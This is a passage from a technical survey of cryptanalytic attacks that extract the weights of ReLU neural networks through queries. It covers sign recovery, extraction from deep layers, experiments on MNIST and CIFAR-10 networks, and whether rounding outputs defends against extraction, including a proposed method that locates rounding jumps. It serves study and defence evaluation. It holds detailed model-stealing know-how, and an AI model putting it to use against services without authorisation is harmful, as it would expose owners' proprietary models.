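c₁ + c₂ = −2 and −½c₁ + c₂ = −2,

so c₁ = 0 and c₂ = −2. The first neuron is inactive, and its signature gives −2 at this input, so the sign is right. The second is active and its signature gives 3, which is right too.

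This takes only n + 1 queries, but the n steps have to be independent, and inactive neurons in earlier layers reduce the number of directions in which the attacker can move a later layer's inputs. In a network with 3,072 inputs and hidden layers of 256 neurons, Canales-Martínez and colleagues counted an average of 127 independent directions after the first hidden layer, 80 after the second, and 68 from the fourth onwards, far too few to solve for 256 unknowns. The method still works in the second hidden layer if the network does not widen, because the attacker can then usually find an input that activates the entire first layer. In later layers, like the 2020 sign test, it works only if the layers keep shrinking.

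### The neuron wiggle

For the layers in between, Canales-Martínez and colleagues test one neuron at a time. The attacker starts at a critical point x* of the target neuron and looks for a small input step Δ, called the wiggle, that changes the neuron's weighted sum as much as possible. The ideal change in the layer's inputs is parallel to the neuron's weight vector. The attacker finds the nearest change that the earlier layers allow and computes a Δ that produces it. This doesn't require knowing the sign, because reversing the weight vector only reverses the step.

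Other neurons respond to the wiggle as well. For a step towards the target's active side, let S be the change in the output that comes through the target and N the change that comes through all the other neurons. The output then changes by S + N. A step the other way reverses N, and the target's ReLU blocks its own contribution, so the output changes by −N. The attacker compares the two sizes:

(S + N)² − N² = S² + 2SN.

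If S and N have the same sign, this is positive, and the output always moves more on the active side. If they have opposite signs, it is positive only when |S| is more than twice |N|. With S = 1 and N = −0.3, the changes have sizes 0.7 and 0.3, and the attacker decides correctly. With N = −0.8 they are 0.2 and 0.8, and the attacker picks the wrong side. If N is equally likely to help or to hinder, whatever its size, the chance of a correct decision is

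½ + ½·Pr(|S| > 2|N|),

which is better than a coin toss as long as the target sometimes dominates.

How often the target neuron's change dominates depends on how much control the attacker has. Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate that, in networks with random weights, an attacker with full control can change the target's weighted sum about as much as those of all the other neurons in the layer combined. With only d independent directions in a layer of n neurons, the target's change is multiplied by √(d/n). For 68 directions and 256 neurons, this factor is about 0.5, so the signal is about half as strong. The system of equations, by contrast, has no unique solution if even one equation is missing.

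Each critical point gives one vote on the neuron's sign, and the attacker repeats the test at many critical points of the same neuron. Each point activates a different set of later neurons, which changes both S and N. If the network has several outputs, the attacker compares the lengths of the two output changes as vectors, because the outputs are unlikely to all be misleading at once. The majority decides the sign, and its share of the votes is the confidence. Canales-Martínez and colleagues used 200 votes per neuron. In the seventh hidden layer of their largest network, one neuron received 165 votes for the right sign and 35 for the wrong one. Another received 95 for the right sign and 105 for the wrong one, so the attack assigned it the wrong sign.

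For a related voting method, Biswas and colleagues state that if the votes are independent and each is right with probability at least ½ + γ, a majority of L votes is wrong with probability at most exp(−2Lγ²). For 200 votes, this bound is under 2% when γ = 0.1 and about 1 in 8,000 when γ = 0.15. They add that the bound does not prove that γ is positive for any particular neuron. If a neuron's votes are wrong more often than right, extra votes make the wrong answer look more certain.

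### The last hidden layer

Votes are least reliable in the last hidden layer because only a fixed affine map follows it, so each neuron's effect on the output is the same at every critical point. For a neuron with a small outgoing weight, the votes are wrong at nearly every point, and trying more points does not help.

But fixed coefficients also permit a direct solution. The attacker first measures each neuron's coefficient cₖ from the second difference of the output at one of its critical points, which is the same whichever side is active. At any input x, let eₖ be the weighted sum that the signature gives. The neuron's output is max(0, eₖ) if the signature has the right sign and max(0, −eₖ) if not, so

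f(x) = b + Σₖ cₖ·[sₖ·max(0, eₖ) + (1 − sₖ)·max(0, −eₖ)],

where b is the output bias and sₖ is 1 for a right sign and 0 for a wrong one. The only unknowns are b and the sₖ, and the equation is linear in them, so n + 1 random inputs are generally enough. In the small network the coefficients are 6 and −2. The inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 2) give

9 = b + 9s₁ − 10s₂ and 0 = b + 9(1 − s₁) − 10s₂.

Subtracting leaves 9 = 18s₁ − 9, so s₁ = 1 and the first signature has the right sign.

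### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Canales-Martínez and colleagues tried the methods on a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network has 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, ten outputs and 1,249,802 parameters, and it classifies 52% of the test images correctly. Solving the system of equations gave every sign in the first two hidden layers, using 257 queries and about 16 seconds per layer. The wiggle was right for every neuron in layers 3 to 6 and for 253 of 256 in layer 7. The three errors had low confidence, and the researchers expected that using more critical points would correct them. The last-layer method found all 256 signs in layer 8 in about three minutes.

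The reported total time of about 30 minutes on a 256-core computer is a projection. It assumes one core for each neuron in a layer and an average of 234 seconds per neuron, which gives about four minutes per layer and 32 minutes for eight layers. A real run would probably take longer, because a layer is finished only when its slowest neuron is, and the slowest in layer 7 took 684 seconds. The difference is still negligible compared with making 2²⁵⁶ guesses per layer.

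Foerster and colleagues raised the more serious objection that the experiment recovered only signs, because the researchers assumed correct signatures instead of extracting them. To see how long a full attack would take, Foerster and colleagues put the 2020 signature extraction and the wiggle into one program and timed both. For second layers of 25 and 30 neurons, where exhaustive search takes more than a day, the wiggle took 5.0 and 6.5 seconds, while signature extraction took 29 and 42 seconds and was now the bottleneck. Sign recovery had still looked slower when they ran the two original programs separately, but only because the programs were implemented differently.

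### Neurons that more votes do not fix

Foerster and colleagues also tested whether extra critical points would correct the remaining errors. Confidence levelled off after 10 to 15 votes, and many neurons stayed uncertain however many votes they received. Cutting the votes from 200 to 15 made sign recovery 11 to 16 times faster with little loss of accuracy. Neurons with correct signs typically had confidence above 0.75, and those with wrong signs averaged 0.64.

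The difficult neurons have weights very similar to those of other neurons in their layer, so a wiggle aimed at one also affects the others. The researchers checked this by altering the weights of two such neurons. The vote gave the correct sign with high confidence when they moved a neuron away from the similar ones, but the wrong sign with high confidence when they moved it into the middle of the group. High confidence is therefore good evidence that a sign is correct, but does not guarantee it.

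The attacker guesses signs only for the neurons with the lowest confidence. A wrong sign corrupts the next layer's signatures, so the attacker starts extracting that layer once for each combination of the doubtful signs and drops the runs that fail. Five doubtful neurons need 32 parallel runs. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks tested, no more than ten neurons were doubtful or wrong, which means at most 1,024 runs. The number of runs still grows exponentially, but with the number of doubtful neurons, which is much smaller than the width of the layer.

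With these changes, Foerster and colleagues reported extracting an MNIST network with 16,721 parameters and two hidden layers in 98 minutes, down from at least 150. They also warned that earlier studies had based reported improvements on unfair comparisons between networks that differed in size and depth, training data or random seed. The attacker's random seed alone can change both the running time and the number of errors. On the second layer of one network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, one run took 54 seconds and made no errors, while three runs that differed only in the seed each took over 1,000 seconds and got 4, 5 and 10 neurons wrong.

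Greater depth made extraction even harder. Extracting a second layer of 16 neurons took 19 seconds in a network with two hidden layers and 470 seconds in one with eight. In the eight-layer network, 36 hours of computation recovered 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer and none in the eighth.

### Getting past the third layer

Liu and colleagues traced this failure to two faults in the signature extraction. The first is that many deep critical points yield too few independent equations, which becomes nearly certain as depth increases. The original program still returned a single row of weights at these points, and that row was usually wrong.

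They keep the whole set of possible rows instead and look for a row that also fits other critical points. Their toy network from the previous section shows how. The target is its second-layer neuron with weights (2, −4, −1). At its critical point (10, 3), all three first-layer neurons are active, and the two available equations fit every row of the form

(2 − 5t, −4 + 3t, −1 + 4t).

At (4, 0), where only the first two neurons are active, the attacker learns that the first weight is −½ times the second. Only t = 0 satisfies both conditions, which leaves the weights (2, −4, −1).

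This assumes that both points belong to the same neuron, and the toy network is too small to test that. The two points share two equations, and there are two unknowns, t and the relative scale of the rows, so a solution would almost always exist even if the points came from different neurons. Liu and colleagues combine two points only if they share more equations than there are unknowns, in which case points from different neurons almost never have a common solution. In a network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, trained on MNIST, combining points this way made at least 90% of the target layer's critical points usable. In the fourth layer, about 6% had been usable before.

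The second fault is that critical points from deeper layers can form false groups. Carlini and colleagues had a test for such points, which looks for bends that no extracted neuron explains, but they used it only while following a hyperplane. Liu and colleagues apply the test to every critical point, at 100 places where the point's hyperplane would cross the extracted neurons. The test misses some deep points, so they also discard groups that are much smaller than the largest one or that match too many points already known to be deep.

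They also reduced numerical error by rescaling the equations before solving them. The arbitrary scale factors of the extracted neurons can differ widely, from 0.56 to 161.71 in one second layer, and these differences amplify small errors when the attacker solves the equations. Rescaling made the weights recovered in the third layer about ten times more precise.

To find the signs, Liu and colleagues combined the system of equations with the wiggle. In deep layers the system has too few equations, but each neuron known to be inactive at x has a zero coefficient, which removes one unknown. The attacker uses the wiggle's most confident results to remove unknowns until the rest have a unique solution, which gives the signs of the difficult neurons without a vote. Extra equations come from nearby linear regions where some earlier neurons switch on or off but those in the target layer and later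 layers do not. In layers 2 to 8 of the eight-neuron MNIST network, the wiggle alone found 44 of 56 signs and the combination found all 56. On the CIFAR-10 network with 256 neurons per layer, the wiggle made 15 errors and the combination made none. In both tests the preceding layers were already correct.

### How much of the weights they recovered

Liu and colleagues count only effective weights, those connecting two neurons that are both active for at least one input in the test region. They first attacked each layer separately, with the preceding layers given. They tested a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, the architecture on which Foerster and colleagues' attack had failed. They recovered 99.6% of the fourth layer's effective weights in 40 minutes and at least 93% in each later layer.

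In the full attack, where each layer builds on the attacker's own results, they extracted two networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons.

| | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 784 | 3,072 |
| Effective weights recovered, whole network | 99.68% | 99.90% |
| Effective weights recovered, layers 5 to 8 | 85% to 93% | 90% to 95% |
| Share of inputs unaffected by missing weights | 75% | 73% |
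| Relative output error on about that share | at most 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Time | 1 h 47 min | 19 h 31 min |
| Queries | about 300 million | about 930 million |

The whole-network percentages overstate the attack's success because the first layer, which is the easiest to extract, holds 93% of the weights in the MNIST network and 98% in the CIFAR-10 one. The share of unaffected inputs is more informative, and by that measure the copies may be wrong on about a quarter of the test region. A few missing weights can cause much of this. One weight in the seventh layer of the MNIST network affects 11% of inputs, but the attack cannot recover it because the neuron it comes from is inactive at every critical point of the neuron it feeds. More queries would not help recover this weight, though they do help with weights that the search has merely missed.

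These attacks on deeper networks also needed far more queries, roughly 40,000 per weight, compared with about 30 per parameter for the 2020 attack on its largest network with one hidden layer.

The full attack did not finish on the network with 16 neurons per layer. In the seventh hidden layer, it recovered only 12 of 16 signatures, and these were too imprecise to determine the signs. Neither problem occurred when Liu and colleagues attacked that layer with the earlier layers given, so the failure came from error accumulated while recovering the earlier layers.

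### Using every output

A query to a ten-class network returns ten numbers, but signature extraction has generally used one of them at a time. Abad and colleagues combine all ten and need 1,570 queries per neuron once they have a critical point, 75% fewer than the 6,268 needed by their version of the 2020 method. A variant of their method that reads a single output needs the same number, which is what it takes to measure two gradients with 784 inputs, so the saving does not come from the additional outputs. Combining the outputs does improve accuracy in 32-bit arithmetic, where it reduced the error in the direction of the weight vector 13-fold for random networks and 18-fold for trained ones. In 64-bit arithmetic, both variants were almost exact.

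The tests covered only networks with one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons and left out the search for critical points, so the saving in a complete attack could be much smaller. Abad and colleagues also considered working backwards from the output. When a neuron in the last hidden layer switches, the change in the gradients reveals its outgoing weights up to a multiplier, including the sign. In general, they could not determine the biases and signs this way, so this is not yet an attack.

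### Recovery with inside help

Biswas and colleagues also study extraction from deeper layers. Their method is meant for an attacker who sees only labels, but their program also reads gradients, hidden values and the true weights of earlier layers, so they call it assisted extraction. They compare ordinary ReLUs with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small positive constant instead of replacing them with zero. A leaky ReLU only shrinks a direction that an inactive ordinary ReLU would remove from the attacker's control, so the equations in deeper layers should lose less information.

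In eight runs on the largest synthetic network tested, the program recovered 51 to 57 neurons of the deepest hidden layer with leaky ReLUs and none with ordinary ones. The comparison is uneven because the program accepted candidates for leaky ReLUs by checking them against the true weights, but applied a strict numerical test for ordinary ReLUs. The advantage of leaky ReLUs also disappeared in some layers and architectures.

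They then completed the partly recovered networks by training them on the victim's labels. The copies agreed with the victim on 98.9% to 99.9% of new inputs for the two smallest synthetic networks, but only 56% and 58% for two CIFAR-10 networks. When they withheld the true weights from the sign-recovery step, the recovered signs were less accurate, but agreement in predictions stayed high.

### Complete and partial recoveries

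Exact outputs have so far been enough to extract networks that are shallow or very narrow. The table omits the assisted extraction and the tests that covered a single step.

| Network | Attack | Extent of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 128 neurons | Carlini and colleagues | Complete |
| Two or three hidden layers of at most 40 neurons | Carlini and colleagues | Complete |
| Two hidden layers, 16,721 parameters | Foerster and colleagues | Complete |
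| Eight hidden layers of 8 neurons (two networks) | Liu and colleagues | End to end, accurate on about three quarters of inputs |
| Eight hidden layers of 16 neurons | Liu and colleagues | Six hidden layers nearly complete, the seventh in part |
| Eight hidden layers of 256 neurons | Canales-Martínez and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | Signs only, with the signatures given |

In wide networks, the attacker has to compare critical points in pairs, so the work grows at least with the square of their number. Liu and colleagues reached the limits of their hardware on a network with 256 neurons per layer. In deep networks, accumulated rounding error stops the attack first.

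## What happens when scores are rounded?

The attacks described so far compare outputs that often agree in all but their last digits. A service can withhold those digits by rounding every score before returning it. Let s be the rounding step, the gap between neighbouring rounded values. With two decimals, s is 0.01, and rounding changes a score by at most s/2, or 0.005. The network itself still computes in full precision. The same input always gets the same answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query.

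### The error budget

At a critical point x* the attacker measures the second difference

f(x* + ev) + f(x* − ev) − 2f(x*),

where v is a direction of length 1 and e is the length of the step. If the slope along v changes by D at the kink and no other neuron switches nearby, the second difference has size e|D|. Rounding shifts each output by up to s/2. The middle output counts twice, so the total error is at most s/2 + s/2 + 2·(s/2) = 2s, and the relative error is at most

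2s / (e|D|).

If e = 0.01 and D = 1, an attacker who can tolerate a 1% error needs s to be at most 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the scores must have at least five decimals.

Each weight has its own D, so small weights suffer most. Take again the network

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 4) + 10.

At the first neuron's kink, the slope changes by 6 along x₁ and by 3 along x₂ (ignoring signs). With s = 5 × 10⁻⁵ and e = 0.01, each measured change can be off by 2s/e = 0.01. The estimated ratio of the weights is then between 0.4975 and 0.5025, close to the true value of 0.5. A weight one hundredth the size of the first would change the slope by only 0.06, and the same error could be a sixth of that.

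An error of 1% is also too large for an attack on deeper layers, because the attacker uses the first layer's weights in every later calculation. With 64-bit outputs, Carlini and colleagues' 2020 attack finds a layer's weights with a relative error of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, even before refinement. To match that error with e = 0.01 and D = 1, s would have to be at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

### Taking longer steps

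The attacker cannot change s or D but can choose e. Doubling e halves the error. A larger e also means the attacker doesn't need to locate the kink as precisely. If the centre of the measurement misses the kink by a distance t along v, the second difference shrinks to (e − |t|)|D|, and this shrinkage matters less when e is large. The gain ends when e is large enough for the measurement to reach another neuron's kink, because it then mixes the weights of two neurons.

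The longest usable step depends on the network. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* gives counts for six small MNIST networks, all trained with a defence that makes the weights of different neurons similar. From each critical point, the researchers stepped in 1,571 directions and counted how often at least two first-layer neurons switched. This never happened with steps of up to about 3 × 10⁻⁵. With steps of 10⁻⁴, it happened 15 times in about 300,000 probes of one network and never in the other five. With steps of 10⁻³, it happened in all six, but in at most 3.4% of probes. For D = 1 and a tolerance of 1%, a step of 10⁻³ allows s = 5 × 10⁻⁶. The counts leave out kinks from deeper layers, so the true share of spoiled measurements may be higher.

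The attacker also needs to detect when a step has gone too far. Abad and colleagues keep doubling an interval until a local test suggests that the slope has changed. If the output at each end of the interval is off by at most η, the slope is off by at most 2η divided by the interval's length. For rounded outputs, η is s/2, so the bound is s divided by the length.

The experiments used different kinds of computer arithmetic, not rounded outputs, but they show how much depends on the test for whether an interval crosses a kink, where the network's slope changes. In 64-bit arithmetic, none of the 14,400 accepted intervals crossed a kink, and the longer intervals reduced the error in a neuron's weights and bias from about 10⁻¹⁰ to less than 10⁻¹⁴. In 32-bit arithmetic, numerical errors hid many of the kinks. About half the accepted intervals crossed one (55% for random networks and 44% for trained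 ones), and the long intervals made the error 14 times larger for random networks and 60 times larger for trained ones. Rounding the outputs can hide small changes of slope in the same way.

### Rounded probabilities

A service that returns probabilities rounds those instead of the logits. With two classes, the attacker converts a probability p back into a difference of logits with the formula ln(p / (1 − p)). The derivative of this expression is 1 / (p(1 − p)), so

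error in the logit difference ≈ error in p / (p(1 − p)).

The denominator is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as the network becomes more certain. Rounding to the same number of decimals therefore loses much more information at some inputs than at others. Rounding to four decimals changes p by at most 0.00005.

| Probability p | Largest error in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0002 |
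| 0.9 | 0.0006 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 0.05 |

Above 0.99995 the service returns 1.0000 for one class and 0.0000 for the other, and the formula no longer gives a finite number.

The attacker should look for kinks at inputs where p is close to 0.5. At p = 0.5, rounding to four decimals is equivalent to a rounding step of 0.0004 on the logits, and measuring a kink with D = 1 to within 1% requires e = 0.08. At p = 0.999, the equivalent step is 0.1 and the same measurement requires e = 20, which would almost certainly cross other kinks.

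With more than two classes, the attacker takes the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities. The error is roughly the rounding error divided by the first probability plus the rounding error divided by the second, so most of it comes from the smaller probability. In the earlier example with a cat at 0.7054, a dog at 0.2595 and a horse at 0.0351, rounding can change the cat–dog log ratio by up to 0.0003 and the cat–horse log ratio by up to 0.0015. The cat–horse log ratio comes out as 3.0006 instead of 3.

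Rounding inside the computation can instead help an attacker recover a constant added to every logit, the only information about the logits that is missing from exact probabilities. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) studies services that add a user-chosen bias to the logits before producing an answer. Floating-point addition rounds large numbers more coarsely than small ones, and the resulting errors depend on the logits. An attacker who chooses suitable biases can use these errors to recover an original logit, and with it the missing constant. To prevent this, the paper proposes subtracting the largest logit before adding the bias.

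### When only the top scores are visible

A service may also return probabilities for only the few most likely classes. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* tests this case on networks with PReLUs, which are leaky ReLUs whose multiplier for negative inputs is learned during training. The attack converts the probabilities into logit differences and then runs a method designed for raw outputs.

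The search for kinks is the difficult part. To search a line, the attacker has to follow the same logit difference from one end to the other, so the answers at both ends must have two classes in common. If the service returns the top two classes, one end may show classes 1 and 2 and the other classes 3 and 4. In that case, the attacker moves the two ends towards each other until their answers share at least two classes, then searches the shorter piece.

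The researchers attacked three networks with ten classes, reducing the number of visible scores from ten to two.

| Network | Queries, ten scores | Worst-case error, ten scores | Queries, two scores | Worst-case error, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-16-10 | 24 million | 2⁻³¹·⁹ | 33 million | 2⁻³¹·¹ |
| 20-10-10 | 8 million | 2⁻³³·³ | failed | failed |
| 784-10-10 (MNIST) | 0.9 million | 2⁻¹⁰·⁵ | 2.5 million | 2⁻⁹·⁸ |

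The attack succeeded on 26 of the 27 combinations of network and number of scores. The one failure occurred because some of the critical points needed to recover the PReLU multipliers lay where the relevant classes were not in the top two. With three scores, the attack succeeded on the same network using 8.5 million queries. One other run, on the first network with three scores, succeeded but with a much larger error of 2⁻¹⁵·⁸.

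Hiding most of the scores therefore did little to protect these small networks. But the visible scores had full 64-bit precision, and the researchers did not test rounding. Hiding and rounding would probably reinforce each other. The attack picks a random pair of visible classes each time, because always using the top two could make critical points inaccessible. If probabilities are rounded to four decimals, the logit difference computed from 0.01 and 0.002 may be wrong by 0.03, so many random pairs would be too inaccurate to use.

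### Testing the original attack on rounded outputs

Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a course report written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2026, tested rounding directly. They describe its fineness by a number of bits N, with

s = 2¹⁻ᴺ.

Removing one bit of output precision doubles the rounding step. Researchers trained three networks on random data for each of three architectures (20-10-1, 40-20-1 and 10-15-15-1) and ran the published code of the 2020 attack on all nine. A run counted as a success if it finished with an output error below 1 and weights accurate to more than zero bits. The researchers then wrote a new attack for rounded outputs and tried it on the two architectures with one hidden layer.

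| Bits N | Rounding step s | Original attack | New attack, 20-10-1 | New attack, 40-20-1 | Average relative change in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 8 of 9 | – | – | – |
| 32 | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 24 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 20 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 18 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | – | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | – |
| 16 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | about 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
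| 8 | 0.0078 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | about 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | a few percent |

(The new attack also failed on all six networks at 14, 12 and 10 bits. Dashes mark combinations without a reported figure.)

At 64 bits the rounding step is too small to affect ordinary 64-bit outputs, so the first row effectively shows the attack without a defence. At 32 bits the original attack failed every time, although the outputs changed by only about one part in ten billion, which few honest users would notice. That change is still about a million times larger than the noise of 64-bit arithmetic, since 64-bit numbers carry about sixteen significant digits, though Noman and colleagues describe it as smaller.

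They attribute the failure to rounding, which removes the digits on which the original attack depends. The sizes they quote do not quite support this, since they suggest that both the test for straightness and the gradient measurement should have worked at 32 bits. The attack tests whether the function is straight between two inputs by comparing the output at the midpoint with the average of the outputs at the ends, and it accepts a difference of up to about 10⁻⁸. Rounding to 32 bits can change this comparison by at most s, about a twentieth of that tolerance. The gradient measurement uses steps of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, which for D = 1 give a signal of about 10⁻⁶, while the rounding error is at most 2s, or about 10⁻⁹.

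Noman and colleagues also write that the attack relies on output differences of 10⁻¹¹ or less, which would disappear at 32 bits. But their report does not show at which stage the program failed. The result is good evidence that the published program fails on rounded outputs, but much weaker evidence that 32-bit outputs lack the information needed to extract the weights.

### Rounding the weights instead

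An owner might round the weights but not the outputs. Engineers often do this to save memory, and call it weight quantization. Noman and colleagues rounded the weights to N bits and then ran the network in full precision. The original attack remained nearly perfect down to 16 bits and failed only at 8 bits.

Rounding a network's weights affects its function very differently from rounding its outputs. If the owner changes a weight from 0.3333 to 0.33, the result is another ReLU network with slightly different slopes and slightly displaced kinks, and its outputs are as exact as before. An attacker who extracts it gets the rounded weights, which are the ones the service uses. Rounding the outputs turns the slopes into staircases. The function an attacker sees is then constant almost everywhere, so two inputs very close together usually give the same output.

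This difference explains the results at 16 and 32 bits but not the failure at 8 bits. A network with 8-bit weights is still made of exact flat pieces, so the attack should still work in principle. Coarse rounding may create zero weights or nearly identical neurons that the program cannot handle, but Noman and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

### An attack that counts rounding levels

The new attack uses the longest steps it can. Dividing a rounded output by s gives a whole number, its level. To find the slope of f at x in direction d, the attacker queries two points at distance R on either side and computes

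slope ≈ s·[level(x + Rd) − level(x − Rd)] / (2R).

Rounding can shift the score at each end by up to half a step, s/2, so the slope measured over a distance of 2R is off by at most s/(2R). The attacker repeatedly quadruples R until the scores at the two ends differ by at least 64 steps, which limits the relative error to 1/64, or about 1.6%. If there is a kink between the ends, the attacker halves R. If the attacker can't reach 64 steps, they accept as few as four, with an error of up to 25%.

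To detect kinks, the attacker checks that the level at x is halfway between the levels at the ends of the window. The check allows a deviation of 1.5 levels or a tenth of the difference between the end levels, whichever is greater. This is fairly lenient, because a kink exactly in the middle of a wide window would pass even if the slope changed by up to about 40% of its average.

The remaining steps are as follows.

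1. The attacker estimates the gradient at many points along random lines and subtracts each gradient from the next. Where one neuron has switched in between, the difference is its weight vector times an unknown factor.
2. After collecting around 200 such differences, the attacker groups those that point in nearly the same direction and takes the median of each group.
3. The bias comes from the position of the kink, which the attacker takes to be halfway between the two points whose gradients differ.
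4. To find the signs, the attacker tries all combinations in small networks. In larger ones, the attacker splits the neurons into two halves, keeps the best combinations from each and tries them together. The work still grows exponentially, but with base √2 per neuron instead of 2.
5. A least-squares fit gives the weights of the output layer.

As the table shows, this attack works despite 32-bit rounding but mostly stops working between 18 and 16 bits. Noman and colleagues varied the number of lines, the number of points per line and the grouping threshold for one 20-10-1 network. The relative output error was between 0.02 and 0.30 at 18 bits, and at least 0.6 at 16 bits. They also tried one wider network, 80-40-1.

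| Bits N | 32 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative output error | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.74 | failed |
| Queries (millions) | 7.7 | 9.0 | 12.2 | 31.5 | 47.8 | 46.1 |

At 32 bits, the attack needed more than 2,000 queries per parameter, compared with about 30 for the original attack on its largest network. Coarser rounding increased the number of queries further and eventually made the attack fail. Noman and colleagues conclude that owners must round to 16 bits or fewer to protect against both attacks. Rounding to 16 bits changes the outputs by about five parts in a million. They consider 8 bits safe for services that can accept a change of about one part in a thousand.

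### How firm is the threshold?

The study supports its main point, that rounding can defeat one attack but not another. The location of the threshold is much less certain.

The networks are tiny, with at most 40 hidden neurons and about 3,300 parameters, and none was trained on real data. The study also defines success generously, counting the new attack as useful if the copy's average error is less than half the average size of the true output. A copy with an error of 30% or 40% would count, though it is far less accurate than the functionally equivalent copies the original attack produced, where the largest error was below one part in ten million. The best copies in the study, made at 32 bits, had errors of about 10⁻⁴.

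Rounding probably doesn't limit the accuracy of many of these copies. The error on the 80-40-1 network was 12% at 32 bits and 11% at 20 bits, although the rounding step is 4,096 times larger at 20 bits. Other parts of the method, such as placing each kink halfway between two sampled points, are more likely causes of the error.

The study's test of a deeper network also contradicts the claim that 8 bits is safe. Noman and colleagues extended the attack to the second hidden layer of a 10-15-15-1 network and obtained relative errors of 0.117 at 32 bits, 0.122 at 16 bits and 0.114 at 8 bits. By their definition, all three runs succeeded and only the 4-bit run failed. They call this result preliminary because it comes from a single network. It may also overstate how much of the network they recovered, because the last step fits the output layer to the victim network's outputs, and such a fit can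 reproduce some of the function even if the hidden neurons are wrong. The study doesn't report the error for a copy with deliberately wrong hidden neurons, which would have shown how much of the match came from the fit alone.

Noman and colleagues explain the threshold by saying that a window has to cross many levels, which conflicts with the need to stay inside one linear region. At 16 bits, however, 64 levels correspond to a change of only 0.002 in the output, and their figures for the rounding error imply an average output of about 1.5. Unless the slopes are very small, a short window should be enough, and networks with 10 or 20 neurons have few kinks to avoid. The conflict must arise once rounding is coarse enough, but it seems unlikely to explain the failures at 16 bits.

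*Breaking TraintoDefend* cites this study and attacks that use only labels, and concludes that limiting output precision does not generally prevent extraction. The experiments support that conclusion for fine rounding, at least for very small networks. Support for it under coarse rounding comes mainly from the label-only attacks and the geometry of rounded functions.

### Measuring the distance between jumps

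Noman and colleagues point out that the rounded output jumps exactly where f crosses a half-integer multiple of s, but their method only counts the jumps between two chosen points. An attacker could measure a slope more accurately by using binary search to find the position of each jump. Noman and colleagues did not test this, so the case for it rests on reasoning alone. The service rounds its outputs but not its inputs, so forty halvings reduce an interval of length 1 to about 10⁻¹².

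Between one jump and the next, f changes by exactly s. If both lie in the same linear region,

|slope| = s / (distance between the jumps).

If scores are rounded to the nearest 0.01 and the rounded score jumps each time the input increases by 0.004, the slope has magnitude 0.01/0.004 = 2.5. Its sign depends on whether the score rises or falls at each jump. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how precisely the attacker can locate the jumps, and hardly at all on how coarse the rounding is.

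The small network from earlier shows how far this can go. On the line x₂ = 1, its output is −2x₁ between x₁ = −5 and x₁ = 0, and 4x₁ from there on. Suppose the service returns only whole numbers, so that s = 1. Around the kink at x₁ = 0, the answer changes at these positions:

| Change in the rounded output | 3 to 2 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position x₁ | −1.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

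On the left the jumps are 0.5 apart, so the slope is −1/0.5 = −2. On the right they are 0.25 apart, so the slope is 4. The attacker also knows that the true output is exactly 0.5 at x₁ = −0.25 and at x₁ = 0.125. A line through the first point with slope −2 and a line through the second with slope 4 meet at x₁ = 0, at height 0. The attacker has found both slopes and the exact position of the kink from whole-number outputs. Second differences with steps of length 1 could have been off by up to 33%.

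Kinks located this way can also be used in the original attack's refinement step, which solves for the weights from the positions of distant critical points.

The method needs a linear region wide enough to contain three jumps in the rounded output. The distance between two jumps gives the slope, and a third jump the same distance further on is evidence that there is no kink between them. Three jumps span two levels, compared with a target of 64 for the level-counting attack, so an attacker could tolerate a rounding step roughly 32 times larger, or five fewer bits of output precision.

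Rounding mainly increases the number of queries the attacker needs. Starting from a point where the rounded score jumps, the attacker has to search along each input direction for the next jump. For a network with 784 inputs, at forty queries per search, a full gradient takes about 31,000 queries, compared with 785 when the outputs are exact.

The method also assumes that the service accepts inputs with many digits. If it accepts only 8-bit pixels, the values are 1/255 (about 0.0039) apart, so the attacker cannot resolve a distance of 0.004. Measuring across many jumps would help only if the linear region is long enough. The rounding thresholds also have to stay fixed. Rounding at random is a different defence, which adds noise.

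### Every jump is a boundary between two answers

If the rounding is so coarse that most linear regions contain no more than one jump, distances between jumps are no longer available. A single jump still carries information. The inputs at which the rounded output changes from k·s to (k + 1)·s form the surface

f(x) = (k + ½)·s.

Subtracting the constant (k + ½)·s from the network's output bias gives a network with the same hidden layers whose output is negative on one side of the surface and positive on the other. An attacker who checks only whether the rounded score is above or below the jump is therefore querying a two-class network that returns only a label. The surface is that network's decision boundary. It is flat inside each linear region and generally bends where a hidden neuron switches, and label-only attacks recover weights from these bends.

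Any label-only attack that works on the modified network therefore works on the rounded scores too. Making s larger reduces the number of surfaces, but those that remain are just as sharp. The attacker has at least one to examine as long as the rounded score can take two values. Finer rounding creates more surfaces, which gives the attacker more chances to find a place where a particular neuron causes a bend.

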